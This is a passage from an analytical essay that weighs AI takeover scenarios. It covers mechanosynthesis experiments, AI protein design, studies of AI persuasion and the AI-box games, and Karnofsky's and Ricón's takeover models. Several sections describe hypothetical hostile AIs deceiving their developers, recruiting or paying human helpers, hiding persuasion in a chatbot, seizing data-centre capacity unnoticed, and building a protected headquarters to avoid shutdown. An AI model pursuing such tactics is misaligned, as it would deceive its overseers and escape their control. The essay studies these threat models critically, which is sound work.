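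As far as titotal could tell, the Collaboration ended in the early 2010s without having put a single carbon pair on diamond. Its only experimental team, at the University of Nottingham, was led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, who had criticised the proposals in 2004 and later agreed to test them. Ten months of work on diamond produced a few blurry images, and without clear ones the team couldn't have told whether it had put anything on the surface. Moriarty told titotal that much of the trouble lay with the microscope's tip, which has to be sharp to the last atom. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it, then bring it back. The team moved to silicon, where it used the tip to work a tiny mechanical switch.

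That account was reasonable in 2023 but now needs updating. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which Freitas and Merkle co-wrote, comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atom-by-atom manufacturing. The usual microscope moves one sharp tip over a flat surface. The team instead scattered tall tool molecules on the surface and moved a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each tool holds up a pair of carbon atoms and has a core of adamantane, the smallest of the molecules chemists call diamondoids. The chip comes down until the pair bonds to a prepared spot on it, then pulls away with the pair attached.

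This worked in 184 attempts out of 197, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding new pairs to old ones. Only three years earlier, Moriarty had told titotal that routinely picking up an atom and dropping it again was a much harder problem than pushing atoms around. The result is good reason to drop the view that this basic step was the magic one.

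The experiment is still far from a nanofactory. The surface was silicon rather than diamond, and the temperature was 4 kelvin, about −269°C. The operators lowered the chip by 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and took a new image after each move, which is far slower than a million reactions a second. They had to find a fresh tool molecule for every pair. Setting two four-atom chains side by side takes four successful steps, and the success rates that Cowie and colleagues measured give about a 70% chance of completing all four. At 93% a step, a run of a hundred steps would finish without an error about once in a thousand tries. The Collaboration's designs for medical robots a micron or so across contain many billions of atoms, so a manufacturer would need something close to the reliability Drexler calculated, or a very good way of correcting mistakes.

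In a companion paper from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It delivered its carbon pair only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which limited them to about five planned steps in a row. They then built a tool with slightly shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium, and it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. This bears directly on the argument with Smalley, because Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product should change the conditions, and doing so worked here. Smalley's list now has a few entries, though it is still very short. Theory alone couldn't have supplied them, because Blue and colleagues calculated that the two bonds competing to break in the original tool differed in strength by less than 1%, which made it hard to predict which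 would break.

### Could such a machine live outdoors?

In a comment on titotal's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had mostly shifted to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons, and these bonds hold all of diamond together. titotal pointed out that the new name is no improvement, because living things are full of covalent bonds, including those along the backbone of every protein. Yudkowsky was thinking of how proteins fold. Much weaker forces, which he likened to static cling, do much to keep a folded protein in shape. A machine with strong bonds throughout would be tougher and could store more energy.

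Yudkowsky starts from algae, which show that molecular machines can copy themselves. He argues that evolution could never have reached the best designs because it works by small mutations, each of which has to be useful on its own. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so evolution rarely produces freely rotating wheels, but an engineer can design both parts together. He concludes that a whole class of machinery more capable than biology is possible but never evolved, and he treats it as a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could use against us.

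*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (bhauth, 2023) replies that chemistry explains why organisms don't use diamond. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules, and making those requires extreme conditions inside a large container, which a microscopic organism doesn't have. Bone mineral, by contrast, forms from ions that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry. bhauth also says evolution didn't have much trouble producing wheels at the molecular scale, and lists rotary motors that propel bacteria, unwind DNA and repair it.

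One reader objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time and might grow a diamond that way. The blogger answered that an atom inside a diamond is bonded to four other carbons, and that the fourth bond is especially hard to make because the usual methods need room for a hydrogen atom to move or a temporary double bond to form. The reader agreed that this would be very hard for enzymes, though a few routes might be possible.

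In an earlier post, bhauth had raised problems with the rest of the machine. Parts this small would stick together without water between them. A vacuum inside would leak wherever raw materials came in. A machine that used enzymes to make its ingredients couldn't also rely on rigid arms, since enzymes have to flex to work and shake violently at ordinary temperatures. bhauth argued that a designer who dealt with all these problems would end up with an ordinary living cell with a redundant mechanical arm inside. Readers replied that the argument fixed one problem at a time, whereas a designer could change several things at once. One suggested that biological machines could do the multiplying while dry ones made what biology can't.

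These objections carry a good deal of weight against the machine in Yudkowsky's story, a microscopic diamond organism that feeds and copies itself in the open air. They carry much less against Drexler's factory, which can have a vacuum chamber of any size and a power cable. The example of algae does little to bridge the difference, because algae are wet and soft. It shows that self-copying machines can work in water, which Smalley had already conceded. Like leplen ten years earlier, bhauth didn't think the chemistry settled whether a superintelligence could take over, and was careful not to rule out other means.

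### How much could intelligence speed things up?

At the pace of research in 2023, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. AI would speed up some calculations and help with analysing images, tuning microscope tips and positioning atoms. But people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment, and much of the work would be finding out why the last experiment had gone wrong. A program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but no laboratory can run experiments nearly that fast. An AI could have a fully automated laboratory built, but that would be a huge project, and the AI would have to complete it without any nanomachines. If an AI tried, titotal thought people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping it.

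This estimate covered roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. One commenter fairly objected that it therefore left out the point in dispute, which is what a superintelligence could do. When another commenter pressed him, titotal said that even a million superintelligences with only the Earth's resources couldn't invent the technology in a year, because they couldn't set up enough experiments. The commenter replied that nobody knows how much research the problem needs, so estimates should span many orders of magnitude, and a million superintelligences working for a year would be enough for part of that range. That seems right, but it gives fast nanotechnology only a modest probability, which is too low for a story in which everything else depends on it.

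The same commenter argued that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have ruled out cars and flying machines. Experts do have a poor record when they declare things impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine", and nine years later a reactor was working in Chicago. But titotal had said only that nanofactories were a long way off, and pointed out that "at least 100 years" would have been a correct forecast for flying machines in 1600. Nanotechnology enthusiasts have a poor record too. In 1995 Drexler suggested it would arrive around 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

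Smalley once said that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler quoted this back to him in 2003. It has turned out to be a useful caution for both men, for Drexler about how long the technology would take and for Smalley about calling it impossible.

Drexler's calculations are meant to be cautious. He picked designs he could analyse, and a better engineer with better tools could presumably improve on them, so if the calculations are right, they set a lower bound on what physics allows. Yudkowsky's lower bound is on what a superintelligence could do, so it also requires the AI to develop the technology with whatever experiments it can run before anyone stops it. *Nanosystems* does not address whether that is possible. According to Baum's feature, Drexler's own route ran from self-assembling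 molecules to machines that work in liquid, and then, with increasingly better control, to the factory. He called it "a multistage systems engineering effort", whereas the mail-order story allows a week for much the same stages.

### What AI protein design adds

The AI in the story begins by designing proteins, the step where real AI systems have made the most progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed proteins to bind to 16 chosen targets. People wrote the general instructions but made none of the design decisions. The models researched each target, ran open-source design software for one or two days, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, which two outside laboratories made and tested. Of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, 14 had at least one working binder. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*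 (2026) adds that the models completed complex analytical chemistry workflows in minutes. In 2023, the AI help titotal described was mostly with writing code and grant applications.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, released in November, describes general-purpose models designing protein structures by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the counts. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%. The models did much better when they started from proteins that already bound their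 targets. When they redesigned the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 70% of the new versions still bound.

So an AI can now do a fair part of what the first step of the mail-order story requires, and a reader who found that step absurd in 2008 was wrong about it. The laboratory still matters, because nearly nine in ten of the new OpenAI designs failed, and nobody knew which ones until someone made and tested them.

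Suppose that a crude molecular machine needs ten new parts, and that each design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others. If the AI orders only one design per part, the chance that all ten work is around one in four billion. The project becomes feasible, though laborious, if the AI can have each part tested separately. About 20 designs per part give it a 90% chance of finding one that works for that part, and it can order more if none do. The 11% success rate will surely rise, but it comes from proteins that only had to stick to something. A part that has to move, fit with nine others and respond to instructions can fail in more ways.

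The models' skill with proteins also depended on laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no such archive. The main results in the paper by Cowie and colleagues rest on 351 attempts to place a pair of atoms, all on one kind of silicon surface. To learn how to build with diamond, an AI would have to start by collecting the data, and Moriarty's team couldn't get a clear picture of the diamond surface in ten months.

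## Could an AI persuade people to hand it power?

Experiments show that AI systems can change some people's opinions and get them to do small things, such as signing a petition. No experiment has come close to showing that an AI can talk people into giving up control. Yet most takeover stories depend at some point on people doing what the AI wants, such as mixing the proteins in the mail-order story.

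Writers tend to use the word "persuasion" for very different abilities in these stories. An AI might be able to change anyone's mind, however firm their views. It might slightly shift the opinions of millions of people. It might deceive someone, say by impersonating their boss, or it might pay or threaten them. Deception, payment and threats can all work without changing the person's opinions.

### What each story needs from people

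An AI needs the power to change anyone's mind if one particular person stands in its way and it can't get around them. Alexander's hypnotic hum is the extreme version of that power. In a story where voters gradually give AI systems more authority, the AIs have to influence many people for years while others argue back. In the mail-order story, the AI needs one stranger who doesn't know what the work is for, and it could just pay them. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón deliberately assumed an AI that manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist, and still found it dangerous.

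However, the less an ability looks like magic, the less power it brings by itself. An AI that pays a stranger to run an errand gets only that errand done. To control factories or armies this way, it would need a great many such people, or a few who already hold power and keep cooperating once they can see where it leads. Stories often leave out how the AI would get this cooperation. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents persuasion as a takeover story of its own, but describes the plot only as the AI using communication, social engineering and long-term planning "to manipulate outcomes".

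### The AI-box games

The strong claim that a clever enough AI could persuade anyone is famous largely because of some games Yudkowsky played in 2002. People kept suggesting that developers could seal an advanced AI in a computer with only a text channel to the outside. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade someone to let it out. When they said they couldn't imagine any words that would convince them to let it out, he offered to play the AI himself.

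Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player couldn't offer real money or make real threats, and won only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to release it. Yudkowsky staked $10 against Nathan Russell in March and $20 against David McFadzean in July, and both let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, won one and lost two, then stopped.

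Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky said, because the rules forbid both players to reveal it. His reason for the secrecy was that anyone who read a transcript would insist they wouldn't have fallen for it. He was probably right, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether the same approach would work on a different person. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Others took up the game, including Tuxedage, who had won once as the AI and then accepted two more challengers at $300 each. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reported losing both games and refused to release the logs "for any price". One gatekeeper had given Tuxedage a 2% chance beforehand, but afterwards thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time. The other had studied the general advice Tuxedage published after earlier games, and used it to recognise the tactics during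 play.

The games are weak evidence even if every report is accurate. Only a handful were played, mostly between people already interested in AI risk. The gatekeeper had no colleagues to consult and couldn't leave, and nothing real depended on the decision. The standard rules also let the AI player make up the results of any safety test, so a gatekeeper might release an AI that was safe within the fiction. One of Tuxedage's challengers noticed this and insisted on controlling the facts of the fictional world himself.

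A real superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky did in the AI-box games, and it could offer real bribes. The games at least undermine the argument that if someone can't think of anything that would persuade them, nothing would. But several gatekeepers held out, so the games don't support the idea that a good persuader can persuade everyone.

### How persuasive are current systems?

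Later studies used random assignment and large samples instead of volunteers and secret transcripts. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for ten minutes. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds of a participant moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive.

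Without the personal facts, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with them, the same was true on topics where people held strong views. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal facts than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

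In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

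Instructions and training affected persuasiveness most. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of the same OpenAI model, which differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Ten times as much computing power in the initial training added only about 1.6 points, and personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The models were nearly as persuasive without knowing who they were talking to, whereas stories about manipulative AIs often have the AI study each victim for weaknesses.

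The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. The false claims don't seem to explain the gains in persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. A model that makes more claims seems to make more inaccurate ones as well.

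*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters, and none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Of the people who began by opposing the AI's side, 48% ended up supporting it.

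In this experiment the AI wrote messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could say, which falls far short of finding words nobody can resist. A hostile AI would have no reason to slow down, however. Listeners would also be unlikely to notice if it made many false claims, because participants could hardly tell the persuaders who did so from those who made few.

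Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the contest with experts after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A single conversation might be enough for a plan that needs one quick decision, but a plan that needs lasting loyalty would require repeated conversations.

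A takeover would also need people to act, and their opinions are a poor guide to whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

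The contest with experts included a similar test, in which participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers who had worked on behalf of that charity raised it by 7 pence. These are real actions, but they take only a minute or a little money. Nobody has measured how much the effect shrinks when the AI asks for something that could get a person fired.

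### What happens outside the experiment

Researchers paid the participants in all these studies to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

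The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts amounted to roughly 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

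One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Four in ten participants whose chatbot had the hidden instructions never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on work and money, and had added features to the site to encourage conversations about those subjects. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a proper argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

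This is the best evidence against stories in which chatbots quietly win over the public. It isn't conclusive, because Velez and colleagues kept the instructions mild to avoid suspicion and didn't train the models to persuade. A more aggressive chatbot might have changed people's views more, though they would also have been more likely to notice the attempt.

Evidence from elections fits this result. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. But Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted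 for the 2024 elections did not happen. Few voters spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot about a candidate without being paid, so both findings can be true.

Fraud doesn't depend on changing people's opinions. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The employee only had to believe that the instructions came from the company. Experiments on political attitudes don't measure how often such deception would work. But people ran this fraud, they gained money rather than lasting authority, and a check with head office exposed it.

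*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post arguing that a takeover wouldn't need extraordinary persuasion, relies more on "AI psychosis", an informal name for cases in which people develop delusions during long involvement with a chatbot. The post cites these cases as clear evidence that existing AIs can "hack" people, some of whom wreck their lives for no gain.

The cases are alarming, and averages from experiments could easily miss a strong effect on a few people. But the cases are limited as evidence about takeover. The author concedes that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average, and an anecdote can't show how many would have become ill anyway. A delusional person would also be an unreliable accomplice, especially for work that requires patience and secrecy.

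### A few points or a few helpers

Sceptics can fairly say that temporarily moving the average person 10 or 15 points on a policy question is nothing like control. In the opinion piece *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon wrote that the scenario in which AI persuasion skews elections "isn't even close", and worried instead about a slow loss of trust in institutions. Sceptics also expect people to adapt. The post on slightly-super persuasion reports a friend's argument that society, unlike a computer, notices strange events and pushes back.

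Some experimental evidence supports this. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that an AI's odds of persuading people were 42% lower if they had first done an exercise in which they played a language model in training. The gatekeeper who read Tuxedage's advice is a smaller example of the same effect.

Defenders answer that the average person is the wrong person to study, because an AI needs only some helpers or one person in the right position. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could back several ambitious people at once and drop the ones who made no progress. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of states with human abilities, so the paper treats their careers as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do through a human proxy. These careers are a better lower bound than diamondoid bacteria because they actually happened. But many more people sought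 the same kind of power and failed, and a proxy who succeeded would have his own army and his own aims.

An AI that seeks helpers also risks being reported, which supporters of the argument from a few helpers tend to leave out. Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help a hostile AI if it asked. An AI that approached 30,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But if one person in a hundred would report the approach, the same 30,000 conversations would produce about 300 reports, and the first report would almost certainly come before the first helper. The AI could improve its odds by choosing people carefully or by hiding what it wanted, though a deceived helper might stop on finding out.

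A more worrying possibility is that the AI asks people for something they already want to give. The same post points out that the heads of AI companies tend to expect AI to turn out well, and that an AI might only have to convince one of them that it was benevolent. The petition experiments make this more plausible, since AI was best at getting action from people who already agreed. Such persuasion would be ordinary, and the outcome would depend on whether other people could check the AI's claim and overrule whoever believed it.

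Defenders are also right that present models don't set a limit on later ones. Still, the evidence so far doesn't suggest that persuasiveness will rise steeply. If the 2025 estimate for computing power held, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points. The newer models in the 2026 contest moved people roughly 13 points, no more than researchers had estimated for the best combination a year earlier, although the issues and participants were different. One commenter on the post expected superhuman persuasion to arrive later than superhuman mathematics, because humans have evolved over a long time to be good at persuading each other. Better training methods could still produce a jump, as they did between the two versions of the OpenAI model.

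Box games would be a good test of the strong claim if a current AI played the prisoner, the gatekeepers were randomly chosen and risked their own money, and the transcripts were published. If AIs won most of these games, and each new model won more of them, it would be hard to keep calling the claim magic. If gatekeepers who had read earlier transcripts nearly always refused to release the AI, that would support the sceptics.

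A useful test of the claim about a few helpers would have an AI ask people for substantial sacrifices over several weeks, after they had been warned about the AI and given someone to consult. A small minority who kept cooperating would matter more than any change in the average. Sceptics would have a much stronger case if that minority stayed close to zero as models improved. We would learn little about payment from either experiment, since people already run errands for strangers who pay them. It is unclear how much an AI could get done through hired strangers before one of them, or somebody watching, worked out what the errands were for.

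## Does the case for takeover survive without exotic technology?

The case for takeover is weaker without exotic technology, but it survives. Writers who gave up nanomachines and irresistible persuasion could still give a hostile AI speed, huge numbers of copies, money, and the kinds of weapons people already make. They mostly assumed, usually openly, that the AI would be hostile and that its copies would cooperate, so that they could ask whether such an AI would win.

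### Asking for ordinary mechanisms

In 2014, the researcher Katja Grace posted MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, asking what an AI might do without the mail-order proteins. A suggestion had to take the AI from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing, using technology that "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years" (by 2029).

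In *Project guide*, a plan for turning such ideas into a paper, Grace and Muehlhauser hoped that a list would help people block particular routes. They also thought that conceivable scenarios would get people to take AI risk more seriously than abstract models do. One MIRI staff member disagreed, commenting under the request that Grace didn't speak for the whole institute and that such stories fix people's attention on vivid but unlikely events. A colleague replied that they had personally asked Grace to post it.

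In many replies, the AI gained power by making money through trading, freelance work or a very successful company. One commenter assumed that taking over the world would mean capturing a quarter of the roughly $85 trillion it then produced each year. By the commenter's estimate, an AI that won the whole market in high-frequency trading would make a billion or two dollars a year, so it would need at least ten thousand times as much.

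Other replies had the AI break into computers on a large scale. A sceptic answered that Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had let its makers damage the Iranian programme but not run it remotely to build weapons. Commenters also proposed that the AI recruit human allies, from ambitious politicians to religious followers, or threaten the world with a pathogen. The threat drew two good objections: carrying it out might wreck the industry that the AI itself depended on, and if such blackmail worked, some group of people could probably do it before any AI did.

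A few commenters thought the AI might not need to take anything. Companies and governments would hand over resources to stay ahead of their competitors, or would follow its advice because those who did prospered. Some people proposed nanomachines again despite the rules against them.

One commenter wanted stricter rules, under which the AI could have any skill that any person has ever had, never tire or make mistakes, and do any number of things at once, provided a human could plausibly do each of them. It could match ten thousand brilliant physicists working on ten thousand problems, but not one super-physicist who discovers new laws and gains powers from them. Under these rules, earning money and renting computers looked easy. Recruiting a secret following was harder to judge. People know how to do every part of it, yet the whole plan struck the commenter as "a different version of 'solve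 nanotech and then eat the world'". A story with no impossible machines can still have this problem, because a long run of ordinary successes can be as hard to believe as a nanofactory.

Another sceptic asked whether the US National Security Agency could take over the world. The agency has tens of thousands of staff, enormous computers, a stock of other people's security flaws, and legal authority. If it couldn't do it, the sceptic asked, why could an AI that starts with none of these? One reply was that the agency can't multiply its staff by taking over computers. Another was that its staff would refuse to go too far beyond their official mission. The second reply implies that an AI made of many copies would have an advantage only if the copies were more united than the agency's staff.

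### One fast mind or millions of ordinary ones

In *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón sided with technological pessimists for the sake of argument. He ruled out nanotechnology beyond what living things can do, any scientific discovery that would radically empower an AI, recursive self-improvement, and persuasion better than the best con artist's. That left an AI that reacts quickly, remembers all public data and plans better than people.

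To show how much this is, Ricón imagined that everyone at Google could communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster. Google had over 100,000 employees, so the imaginary company would do at least ten million years' worth of thinking every year. Ricón thought such a company could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

He also gave his AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable and assumed that all safety work had failed. He did this to find out whether such an AI could win, so the essay gives no reason to expect that one will exist.

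Ricón's short scenarios mostly describe how a takeover might begin. In one, taken from the novel *Daemon*, the AI pays strangers to carry out separate tasks. In others, it attacks military leaders or tampers with equipment while arms manufacturers are building it. In the most detailed one, the AI poses as the reclusive founder of a robotics company, hires people who never meet their employer, and ends up with factories that run themselves. Ricón acknowledged that the employees might talk about how fast the work was going, that somebody would eventually notice an automated factory, and that the AI would then have to defend it.

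He concluded that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. He wasn't sure that anyone, however clever, could develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. So the scenarios make a strong case that an AI could do terrible damage with ordinary means, but they stop well before it controls the world.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed even less capability for each AI in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). His AIs can each do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and they are dangerous because there are so many of them.

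The number comes from comparing the computation needed to train a model once with the computation needed to run it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. If the training had taken three months, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

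Three hundred million AI copies would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so Karnofsky treated 300 million as a starting point.

The calculation is correct, but it depends entirely on two uncertain inputs, the compute needed to train the AI and the compute needed to run each copy. If training took 10²⁶ operations and a copy still needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training compute could run about 30,000 copies for a year. Better training methods would therefore bring human-level AI sooner, but with far fewer copies at first.

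Ricón objected that Karnofsky had counted processing power but not memory. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory. The thousand or so processors that reportedly trained it had 32 gigabytes each, so together they could hold only about 90 copies, though they had enough processing power to run tens of thousands. The objection is fair, but 90 undercounts the workers, because one copy in memory can handle many conversations at once. Ricón didn't think the dispute mattered much, since one very capable system was enough to worry him.

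A real run of AI agents now gives some sense of scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question mathematicians had worked on for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for a single agent working nonstop. Karnofsky's 300 million copies working for a year would do three million times as much work.

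The commenter who did the trading calculations in 2014 also wrote that an AI "won't come up with general solution to the Navier-Stokes equation". OpenAI's proof isn't a general solution, so the commenter wasn't strictly wrong, but the commenter's confidence now looks misplaced.

Ten thousand agents can evidently make fast progress together on a hard problem, which might have seemed the most fanciful part of Karnofsky's argument in 2022. The rest of his argument remains untested. OpenAI chose the problem, supplied the computers, and had a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line. Agents attempting a takeover would instead have to hide their goal from the company running them, and they could not check beforehand that their plan would work.

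### A safe base and an arsenal

Copies running on other people's servers are easy to switch off, because once the danger was obvious, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky's AIs would therefore first try to get an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people to own it for them, deceive the company whose computers they were using, or make a deal with a government. The headquarters would then grow until attacking it was as unattractive as attacking many small countries is today. Once it was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join in, and together they would overpower everyone else.

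Karnofsky called this part speculative and offered it only as an example of how things might go. He also thought a world in which people deliberately ran very few AIs might be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped system would have plenty of computing power to rent and few competitors for it.

Ricón was more optimistic about keeping an AI contained. A very large model can't run on ordinary home computers, so it could usefully copy itself only to large data centres, most of which belong to a handful of companies. If those companies' security held, people would have a good chance of stopping it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who reviewed the essay, replied that an AI could seize a large share of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing. Ricón agreed, and took this as a reason for the companies to spend heavily on preventing it.

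Another way to avoid exotic technology is to keep the superintelligence but give it only familiar weapons. In 2023, one writer responding to Aaronson, Shermer and Smith dismissed nanotechnology as a "magical" extra that the argument didn't need, since drones, robots, computer attacks and pathogens would be enough. The writer argued that lopsided conflicts are usually rather boring, and that the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs required only steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease.

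In this writer's story, the AI starts as an adviser to the company that built it. It secretly gains control of rival companies' systems, or strikes a bargain with them, and supplies everyone with useful advances. Competing countries then hand their economies and armies to machines they don't understand, while the AI controls what people see of the results. This could take 20 years. The writer thought that automating the economy would be harder than killing people.

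This explains how the AI would make things much better than a beaker of proteins does, since people would build the robots themselves and make money from them. But the doubtful step now comes earlier, when one AI or a secret alliance controls all the leading laboratories for years and nobody finds out. The comparison with the Aztecs also leaves out the large numbers of Indigenous allies who fought alongside the Spaniards because they had their own quarrel with the Aztec rulers. The conquest therefore depended on recruiting people as well as on better weapons.

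Even familiar weapons take a long time to make. A critic of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Cotra pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to production at scale, and that a new American aircraft carrier took about ten. In Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), which follows an imaginary company from training a powerful model to an AI takeover, AIs working as researchers fit decades of innovation into months. The critic doubted that adding researchers would speed up innovation that much. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific progress. Several people also often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that there were already enough researchers and that the discovery wasn't possible until the ideas it builds on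 existed. In many fields, the critic added, the main limit seems to be how much good data the available technology can collect.

The critic also doubted that the AI would make an effective leader. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won loyalty in person, partly through their own exploits, while an AI on a screen would depend more on bribes and threats. Governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it acquired.

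One commenter answered most of these points, arguing that people have often governed through figureheads, that future AIs would learn about people by talking to millions of them, and that AIs would think and share ideas much faster than human scientists do. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter thought that enough intelligence could replace many of the experiments. The commenter guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years, and supposed that the critic might say three to ten years. If so, their ranges overlap, and they disagree about whether anyone should count on the shorter estimates. The evidence on mechanosynthesis and protein design gives little support for a one-day transition.

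The lead times are a bigger problem for Cotra's and Yudkowsky's stories than for Karnofsky's. His AIs might invent new weapons, but they could also take over existing equipment, or buy factories and mass-produce something familiar. They could wait fifteen years if nobody noticed what they were waiting for.

### Would the copies act together, unnoticed?
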